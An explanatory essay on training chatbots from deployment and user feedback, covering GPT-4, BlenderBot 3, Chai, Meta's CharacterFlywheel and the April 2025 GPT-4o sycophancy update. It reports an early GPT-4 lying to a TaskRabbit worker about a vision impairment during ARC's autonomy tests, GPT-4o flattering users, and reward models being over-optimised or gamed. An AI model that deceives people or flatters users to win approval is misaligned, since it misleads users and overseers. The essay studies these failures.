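The 82% is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 of 100 disallowed requests, GPT-4 would have answered nine. Jailbreaks could still get harmful content out of GPT-4.

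As usual with a new generation, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of user feedback. The two rows on made-up information are a small clue. The data for the first included users' flags, while the second used comparisons generated by GPT-4 instead and showed the larger gain. But the two tests measured different faults, and one may have been easier to fix.

On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. OpenAI attributes such results mainly to pre-training rather than human feedback, since GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. By contrast, most of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, came after RLHF. The pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test. However, OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions had slipped into the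 RLHF data. Post-training also made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.

The comparison on users' prompts is probably the best evidence of everyday usefulness, because labellers judged which response the user would have wanted without knowing which model wrote it. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, another version of the older model, GPT-4's share of preferred responses fell to 61.1%. So for many requests, people who switched to GPT-4 would not have noticed a better answer.

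### The argument for release

Soon after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI had to defend its approach in public. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had signed a letter calling for a temporary pause in the development of large language models, and Italy had banned ChatGPT over possible breaches of data protection law, as Tech Monitor reported. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published that April, argues that laboratory work can prevent foreseeable risks, but that nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It therefore recommends that developers release each system cautiously to a growing group of people, watch what happens and improve the safeguards. It also cites user reports of wrong answers as a main source of the data used to improve GPT-4's accuracy.

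By March 2025, OpenAI had tied the case for learning by release to its view that AI would progress gradually rather than in a single jump. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, using today's model reveals problems the next one is likely to share, while the stakes are still fairly low. On this view, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

The argument requires more than continuity. Someone has to notice the failures, and the developer has to be able to correct them before they do great damage. The lessons also have to apply to stronger models, and the release must not speed up competitors by more than the learning is worth.

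### Two accounts of GPT-2

In its 2025 post, OpenAI said it had held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected a sudden jump. It described the decision as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power.

A year earlier, in a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) had described GPT-2 differently, as its first attempt to learn by releasing a model gradually. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company was unsure whether people would use it for purposes such as phishing emails. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones later, so that people could study the effects of each stage. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full model's weights. On this account, GPT-2 is an odd example of the opposite approach.

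Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made this objection when the 2025 post appeared. He had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2's release. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He also denied that any of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden progress. His larger worry was that if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, a company may come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays a release.

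Brundage has the better case on the history, because OpenAI's own earlier account supports him. The charge about the burden of proof is harder to settle. In the 2025 post, OpenAI also recommends acting before risks have fully materialised and accepts that some models may be too risky for ordinary release, but it does not say how much evidence would justify holding a model back.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Critics wanted the full weights at once, before anyone knew what people would do with them. Nobody can take back weights once they are published, so there was good reason to start with a weaker version. Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster with closed release, in which it keeps the model on its own servers, because it has better options if something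 goes wrong.

### Whether anyone notices the failures

Closed release also makes misuse easier to see. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and OpenAI points out that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. Ordinary errors can be visible too, as when ChatGPT's users flagged enough false answers for OpenAI to train on them.

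Users can flag a false answer only if they know it is false. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI warned that people would come to trust a more accurate model and check it less, while its remaining mistakes became harder to detect. Complaints could then fall faster than errors, and a developer that counted complaints would overestimate its progress.

Deception is even harder to learn about from the person deceived. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether early versions could acquire resources and copy themselves without help. In one task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers knew the excuse was deliberate because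 they had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, which the worker did not see.

The group found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves. Its tests were limited because it could not train the model further for the task and never had the final version, which was better in some relevant ways. Still, OpenAI needed to know about these abilities before it released the model to the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that gradual release can expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them.

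### Whether the developer can correct the harm in time

If ChatGPT gives a false date or a rude reply, the damage is usually slight, and OpenAI can retrain the model. Retraining is less satisfactory when someone has already acted on bad medical advice, because the better model only helps people who ask later. If a model had helped someone start an epidemic, retraining it would not remedy the harm at all.

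OpenAI's argument for release always had limits. In 2024, the company said that under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing severe risks, it would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". In 2025, it added that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users or controlled settings, or release tools the model had developed without releasing the model itself. The limited releases of 2026, discussed in a later section, test how well such restrictions work.

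These exceptions weaken the original argument, because the developer has to recognise a dangerous model before releasing it. OpenAI argued for release because laboratory testing has limits, and in 2024 it described the science of evaluating AI risks as "nascent". For the worst harms, it still has to rely on laboratory testing.

A reasonable reply is that testers only have to find out whether a model has certain dangerous abilities, which is a narrower task than foreseeing everything that millions of people will do with it. They can also improve their tests as they go. While developing GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) used weaknesses in early versions to create evaluations for later ones. Much of that learning came from more than 70 outside experts who tested the model before release, so it is better evidence for repeated testing than for public release.

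### Whether the lessons apply to stronger models

OpenAI had already trained earlier models to refuse harmful requests, but the early GPT-4 still answered the question about bombs, because a newly pre-trained model does not inherit its predecessor's post-training. OpenAI could reuse its prompts, methods and knowledge of how people misused models, but it had to train and test the new model again.

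That is useful as long as the new model fails in familiar ways, but Mowshowitz doubts that it always will. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible cases in which new things became possible fairly suddenly. He calls these phase changes, points at which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He expects the most important ones are still to come, and thinks safeguards may fail at the same time as models become more dangerous, because greater ability can cause both.

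A small case from GPT-4's testing gives some support to this worry. An expert connected the model to a literature search, a chemical catalogue and a synthesis planner, and used this setup to find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that someone could use the same procedure to look for substitutes for dangerous compounds. It would have learned little about this risk from watching people chat with a model that had no such tools. OpenAI had also accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, but still found some capabilities hard to predict.

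Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He said some of OpenAI's new systems might differ too much from their predecessors for the approach to work well. By this standard, the updates to ChatGPT in early 2023 were better for learning than the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

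OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Its 2025 post describes lessons from earlier models and training methods as useful but "not definitive" for future ones. Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for current models, provided developers take proper precautions and use it partly to work out when to stop. This is more demanding than learning how to make the next release safer, since some lessons would be reasons not to release the next model.

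### Whether release speeds up the race

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI worried that competition could lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. The model's system card gives this concern as one reason the company spent six months on safety work. OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch would affect the risk. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce it. OpenAI released the model without the further delay.

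The company added that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, especially when a new ability is easy for people to use. This description fits ChatGPT, though the company did not name it. Staff had launched ChatGPT so quietly that some colleagues missed it, yet Mowshowitz calls it a "starting gun" for spending on language models. He also points out that rivals can copy a released model's abilities by training on its outputs, and that each quick release makes quick releases more normal.

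The best reply is that others were already building similar models. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Meta had built and given away a reconstruction of GPT-3, and about 1,000 volunteers had built an open model called BLOOM, as MIT Technology Review describes. GPT-4 had finished its initial training months earlier, so OpenAI can't have built it because of ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT did change how much money and attention went to the models that came next. Nobody can say how many months that took off the time available for safety work, so the loss can't be weighed against the improvements in the table. This is the weakest part of OpenAI's case for ChatGPT, though it counts for less against later releases because the race had already begun.

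### Time for society to adapt

Releasing a model may be worthwhile even if the developer learns little from it. OpenAI argued in 2023 that society needs time to adjust to increasingly capable AI, and that people contribute more to decisions about a technology once they have used it. Events that spring fit the claim. Within five months of ChatGPT's launch, a European government had banned it, prominent technologists had called for a pause, and the US president was telling AI companies to put safety first. A model that only OpenAI's staff could use would probably not have prompted these reactions.

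But people need time to adapt, and releasing a model can shorten that time by attracting money that speeds up work on the next one. A school that has just rewritten its homework policy for one model gains little if a much stronger one arrives the next term. The argument therefore supports releasing weaker models early, with long enough gaps for people to adapt, but not releasing each model as soon as it is ready.

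Developers can also give warning without releasing a model publicly. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested that the developer of a model with severe risks could first tell the operators of critical infrastructure what the model can do, or limit access to it, so that they had time to prepare. It compared this to security researchers' custom of keeping a software flaw secret until the people responsible have had a chance to fix it.

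## Chat products that trained on user behaviour, 2022–2025

OpenAI publicly justified releasing models mostly as a way to find mistakes and misuse. Meta and Chai, a chatbot app company, also released chatbots to train on what people did with them. These bots were mainly for conversation and entertainment, where there is often no correct answer to check, so it made sense to judge a reply by how the user reacted.

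### How behaviour becomes a training signal

The developer chooses an event that the product already records, such as the user sending another message within ten minutes. Each of the bot's past messages gets a label s, which is 1 if the event followed and 0 if it didn't. The developer then trains a model to estimate p, the probability that the event will follow a given message. The loss for one message is:

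$$-\left[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\right]$$

If the model predicts an 80% chance that the user will write again, the loss is 0.22 if the user does and 1.61 if the user leaves.

InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A chatbot user normally sees only one answer, so their behaviour labels only that answer. These labels cost almost nothing to collect, but they also reflect things other than the answer, since a user may stop writing because the bot was dull or because they had something else to do.

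A developer can use the resulting model to pick the best of several replies before the user sees any of them, to select examples for training, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the riskiest use, because training will exploit any mistake in the model's predictions.

### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). After a thumbs-down, the site asked for a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot apologised.

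By mid-November, users who agreed to share their data had held about 227,000 conversations with the bot. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed these conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Users had reacted to about 4.5% of the bot's messages, compared with the 0.1% that received hearts in Han and colleagues' later study at Meta.

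Many users provided poor training data. In about a quarter of the conversations, a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages, often because people were baiting the bot or being offensive. Some of their feedback could also have been malicious. Shuster and colleagues describe a test in which half of the simulated users were trolls who gave misleading feedback. Standard training then produced an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when all the users were helpful. Removing suspicious examples, partly based on how trustworthy each user's other feedback seemed, cut the rate to 12%.

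Sincere users also sometimes disagreed with paid raters. Crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the messages that users had liked, 82.5% of those with no reaction, and 53.2% of those that users had marked as nonsensical. User ratings were somewhat informative, but a developer who treated every thumbs-down as a fault would have trained the bot to avoid many acceptable replies.

Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 94,000 thumbs ratings from users and another on about 23,000 labels from crowdworkers. The first classified 80.7% of test messages correctly and the second 88.8%, but the test favoured the second because crowdworkers' labels also supplied the correct answers. Combining the two sources, after removing unreliable users, gave 89.2%, so users' ratings added little once the paid labels were available.

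Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were more useful for training a reward model than for training the chatbot directly. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version, the team's main reward model rated 83.3% of the starting model's replies as good. Training directly on the users' ratings raised this to 85.1%. When the team trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to label all the bot's past messages, the figure rose to 89.5%. The reward model filled in the many missing labels and probably corrected some of the mistaken ones.

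For the full-size BlenderBot 3x, the team repeatedly labelled replies this way, then trained the bot to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In live use, thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages, while thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%.

This is unusually direct evidence that deploying one model can improve the next, because both bots started from the same pre-trained model. It doesn't show how much users' judgements contributed, since BlenderBot 3x also learned from crowdworkers' labels and used a different training method. The crowdworkers' comparison covered only 213 conversations, all with safe contexts.

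Training on general feedback did not make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, an automatic classifier labelled 64.2% of the small model's replies safe before training with the reward model and 59.8% after. The team then raised the figure to 99.6% by adding examples in which the bot changed the subject when a topic was unsafe, along with examples that discouraged it from doing so in harmless conversations.

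### Chai's engagement model

Chai's app offered bots that acted as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues set out to make these bots more engaging without paying anyone to judge replies.

Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels and other literature. It wrote four possible replies to each message. A small reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. This method did not change the chatbot's weights. The reward model that worked best was trained to predict whether the user would send at least two more messages. Others predicted whether the user would press the button for a different reply, or how many stars the user would give.

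The star ratings were not very informative, because 84.3% were the maximum of four. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.24%, with a margin of error of 2.47 points, while one trained on 12 million examples of whether people kept chatting lengthened them by about 51%. Ten times as many training examples added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for ten times as many parameters in the reward model.

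Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to different systems for 30 days and compared each with the same chatbot without a reward model. The number of people who came back did not increase as much as the length of conversations.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
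| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If Chai had chosen among the three systems by conversation length alone, it would have picked the one with the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably not due to chance.

The paper's abstract claims that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, but that figure is less reliable. The largest gain in the results is 54%, from a system that also used a chatbot with different training. The preprint still contains placeholders where some numbers should be.

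### One cycle of CharacterFlywheel

Meta later applied similar ideas to a much larger product, AI Studio, which lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025. It started training each version from Llama 3.1, an existing Meta model with 70 billion parameters, so the versions were updates rather than new generations, and better pre-training cannot explain the gains between them.

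Each cycle started with conversations from the version in use. Filters removed material that raised privacy or safety concerns, and software discarded near-duplicates. The team then adjusted the mix so that at least 10% of the samples came from the first turn of a conversation and no character supplied more than 3%. The 3% cap was meant to keep the model from learning mainly from a few popular characters.

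Annotators then read a character's description, a conversation and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging reply. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote some poor replies. In separate sessions, they chatted with the characters and made mild attempts to get them to break character. The team removed pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, because a reward model might otherwise learn to prefer replies that were long or had many emojis.

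The team trained two preference models on these choices. One scored each reply separately and was trained with the same pairwise loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The other compared two replies and picked the better one. The team used the first model's scores to guide reinforcement learning, and used both models to evaluate new versions of the chatbot, since a version that had learned to exploit one might not do as well with the other. Smaller models predicted user signals, including whether a person would continue chatting, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment.

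The next step was rejection sampling. For each recent prompt, a model generated several replies, and the highest-scoring one was added to the training set if it passed a threshold. The models that generated replies included 405-billion-parameter versions that Meta did not deploy, so the smaller model could learn from larger ones.

The new version then went through three training stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned to imitate the selected replies, along with safety examples and Llama's original post-training data, which helped preserve its general skills.
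- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones without using a separate reward model. Meta used it for small, urgent corrections to safety and style.
- Reinforcement learning then raised its scores from the first preference model, using prompts from recent conversations.

As with InstructGPT, each exercise in reinforcement learning ended after one reply, so Meta optimised single replies and hoped that better conversations would follow.

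Before release, the team ran safety tests and standard benchmarks, and checked how often the preference models ranked the new version's replies above the current version's. Finally, it ran an A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and another 10% on the current one. The team compared the two groups after seven days.

### Breadth and depth

Meta judged the A/B tests by two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of the test period on which people engaged with the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. Nie and colleagues give daily participation and total messages sent as examples of what they count. With those examples, the measures are:

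$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{days on which user } i \text{ took part}}{\text{days in the test}}$$

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\text{messages sent by all users}}{\text{number of users who sent any}}$$

Here n is the number of users in the group. For example, a seven-day test might have four users. One chats every day and sends 100 messages, another chats on two days and sends 20, and the other two never chat. Breadth is 9 days out of 28, or 32%, and depth is 60 messages. If the second user had not chatted either, breadth would have fallen to 25%, but depth would have risen to 100 messages. A version that drives away casual users can therefore appear to deepen engagement, so either measure can mislead on its own.

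### What the eight deployed versions gained

The next table gives the A/B results as percentage changes from the version then in use. The win rates show how often the preference model that scored single replies gave the new version's reply a higher score than the old one's. "User" prompts came from the public, and "internal" prompts from people testing the model for Meta.

| Version and date | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
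|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9, September 2024 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10, September 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11, October 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12, November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13, January 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14, February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
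| V15, March 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions gained in both breadth and depth, not seven as Nie and colleagues report. Seven gained on each measure, but they were not the same seven. Four of the six, V10, V11, V13 and V14, had gains that were statistically significant at the 95% level on both measures. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. The table leaves out candidates that Meta rejected before deployment.

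Some of the gains came from new features. V9 let users request pictures, which added about 1.7% to breadth, roughly V9's whole gain. V10 could also send pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for its improvement.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that fresh conversations help. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from users of the latest version and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Both copies learned from real users, so the difference shows the benefit of collecting new prompts after each update.

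Preference models also went out of date. One trained on judgements up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch of static conversations, but only 55.8% in November's. After the team added the November judgements, accuracy on the November batch rose to 72.5%. A developer that reused an old reward model on a new version's replies might be relying on predictions little better than chance.

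Use also revealed that the model often answered Hindi messages in English, partly because the preference model scored English replies higher. To correct this, the team collected new comparisons and examples of the failure from live traffic. The rate of language errors on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

But public use can't explain all of the improvement. Characters broke their instructions in 26.6% of test replies at V2 and 7.5% at V7, and most of the overall improvement came before the public launch. Annotators had been marking and rewriting out-of-character replies, so their work is the more likely explanation.

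The model got worse at some general skills. At V7, it scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. The MATH score later rose to 58.7%, but the MBPP score had fallen to 55.8% by V14. Few people who chat with fictional characters will mind, but the results show that an update can improve a model on Meta's main measures while making it worse at other work.

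### The failure of V12

On public users' prompts, the preference model chose V12's replies over the older version's 70.7% of the time. In the A/B test, however, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. On internal prompts, the same preference model chose V12's replies only 43.7% of the time.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning had pushed V12 towards replies unlike those the preference model could score reliably, so V12's scores rose while engagement fell. They think V12 had adapted too closely to the user conversations in the training data and did not improve in wider use.

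Meta's team also mentions excessive emojis, but their description of a surge around V11 and V12 is hard to reconcile with their own table, where 16.7% of V12's replies contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% of V10's. In a separate experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Earlier messages in the training conversations contained emojis, and the model copied their style. One version's habits can reach the next this way even if the reward model doesn't favour them, so Meta began cleaning the conversations it used as prompts.

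After V12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%. It would now treat a very high score as a warning sign, along with a large gap between the scores on user and internal prompts.

The 65% ceiling is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for that exact number is thin. Nie and colleagues say that later versions stayed within it, but V14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth. V11 also exceeded 65% and did well. The gap between the user and internal win rates separates V12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for V12 and about 11 for V14. Internal prompts were also more informative than the ceiling suggests, since the only two versions with internal win rates below 50%, V8 and V12, were the two that failed to gain on both measures. However, with eight versions and one clear failure, any rule could fit by luck.

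### Why annotators' preferences came first

Meta had far more data on user behaviour than judgements from annotators, but it relied mainly on the annotators for its reward signal. It could give them consistent instructions, balance the replies they compared and discard misleading pairs, but it had much less control over why users gave a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up when a bot asked a useful clarifying question, but did react to the final answer. A model that predicted thumbs-up ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, when the bot was thanking or flattering them, so the model could learn to reward flattery. OpenAI had encountered a similar problem in ChatGPT.

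The models could also rely too much on the type of conversation. Users reacted positively at different rates in romantic role-play and in requests for pictures, so a model could predict reactions from the topic without assessing the reply. It could also rate a dull reply highly because the earlier conversation had been pleasant.

For these reasons, Meta did not use predicted behaviour as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It used two predictions, whether a user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. A mistaken prediction could put a poor example into the training set, but the chatbot could not keep adjusting its replies to exploit the mistake.

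Annotators' judgements were also noisy. In one test, three people reviewed each pair of replies. After training on these judgements, a preference model was barely better at predicting the choice of one randomly selected annotator, with accuracy still close to 60%. On pairs where all three agreed, its accuracy rose from about 67% to 71%. Testing only against single opinions would have hidden most of this improvement.

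Users' behaviour still had a decisive role. Annotators mostly shaped the training of each version, but Meta then judged whether it had succeeded by breadth and depth, two measures of users' behaviour. V12 shows why Meta needed that second check.

### Feedback in ordinary conversation

Most users never press a feedback button, but many say what they think in their next message. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied how to extract this feedback by classifying users' messages. In 2025, Jin and colleagues at Meta worked on reinforcement learning from user conversations, which uses the immediate feedback in each turn. Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a comment can explain what went wrong, but the developer has to interpret it.

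An experiment that Shuster and colleagues summarise suggests how much detailed feedback can improve a chatbot. Paid testers gave several kinds of feedback on chatbots that searched the web. Before training on any of it, a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 2 gave good replies 33.2% of the time. Training on testers' free-text comments raised this to 37.0%, and training on better replies written by the testers raised it to 40.3%. Feedback on the step that had failed, such as a poor search query, was the best single source, at 42.0%. Ordinary users will rarely be that precise, and Liu and colleagues had mixed results with complaints from real chat logs.

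Polite feedback can also make failed attempts look successful. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small models that attempted tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. In the shopping test, a separate model judged whether each attempt was worth learning from by reading a simulated user's reaction to the purchase. An early version of this judge treated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A later version still classified polite ways of giving up as approval, and three of its five trials collapsed after one night of training on the failures.

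Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, results in four of five trials stayed close to those of a system that knew the true outcomes. Performance then declined, and by day 60 it was no better than when the model judged its own work. Few reactions were clear enough for the model to learn from.

Even a reader that interprets users' words perfectly cannot recover what the users don't know. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task. The reader interpreted their words correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. The experiments used simulated users and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the collapse may be less severe in a large product that mixes in other data. But real customers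 also thank people for work they can't check, and a larger model would lack the same information.

### What engagement leaves out

Engagement is a sensible measure for an entertainment product because people can stop whenever they like, and coming back for a month is better evidence of enjoyment than one rating. Engagement also captures users' reactions that annotators may not share.

Conversation length also depends on things other than enjoyment. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by about 3%, although the words were no worse. Unhelpful replies can also make conversations longer, because someone who has to repeat a request three times sends more messages than someone who gets what they wanted at once.

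The larger omission is that Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' well-being, even though they describe AI Studio as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being. They track faults such as preachy replies and needless refusals, which can make a bot unpleasant but don't show whether its users are better off. If a lonely person chats every evening, breadth and depth both look good whether the bot is helping them feel better or replacing friends. Nie and colleagues cite research on companions that reduce loneliness and on the harm companions can do, so they were aware of both possibilities.

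Users' reactions may not settle the question either, because people can't easily tell how months of chatting have affected them. Meta's A/B tests assign people to versions at random, so surveying both groups about loneliness, sleep and time with friends could help estimate a version's effects. Seven days would probably be too short to detect them. Longer trials are feasible, since Chai kept new users on the same system for 30 days to measure retention.

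## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

Meta had avoided using people's reactions as a direct reward. OpenAI took that risk in April 2025 by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

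### What OpenAI changed

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't give the reward weights or any results from removing one change at a time.

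An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and a frank reply scores 0.6 points higher than a flattering one on the primary reward. Adding the thumbs reward raises the flattering reply's score by 0.4 points relative to the frank one, and a second change raises it by 0.3. The frank reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher, so training makes flattery more likely.

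Users' opinions had probably influenced GPT-4o before this. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues. The report describes a method known inside OpenAI as local user preference optimization, or LUPO, which trained models on users' choices between two answers shown side by side. ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, pre-release versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. Engineers kept using users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

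OpenAI has not confirmed those details in its posts about the update. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, does describe thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the ways OpenAI ordinarily teaches models how to behave. The April update therefore seems to have increased OpenAI's existing reliance on users' opinions.

### Why the update passed

Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

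Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew.

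No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide. OpenAI launched the update despite testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that ChatGPT's flattery was an error in training and testing. Some others in the field thought OpenAI had made it flattering on purpose and backed down only when users objected. Lambert also argues that the people who train chatbots' behaviour were not thinking about retention. OpenAI's product team was thinking about it, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure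 by April. Retention could therefore have influenced the choice of HH even if the people who trained it never considered it.

### Withdrawal and new release rules

Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

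That version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the trouble began in March and much of it continued through the summer, so HH's three days cannot account for all of it. The cases do not show how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and OpenAI says the chatbot's causal role is unsettled.

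After the withdrawal, OpenAI changed its release rules:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Volunteers may try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

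Under the first rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the release of HH. But OpenAI does not explain how strong such doubts must be or who decides. The last rule addresses a gap in OpenAI's reporting. The company publishes its safety tests in system cards for big launches, but it had expected this update to be minor and did not announce it in advance.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

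Lambert thinks OpenAI over-optimised the new reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured this effect at OpenAI two and a half years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

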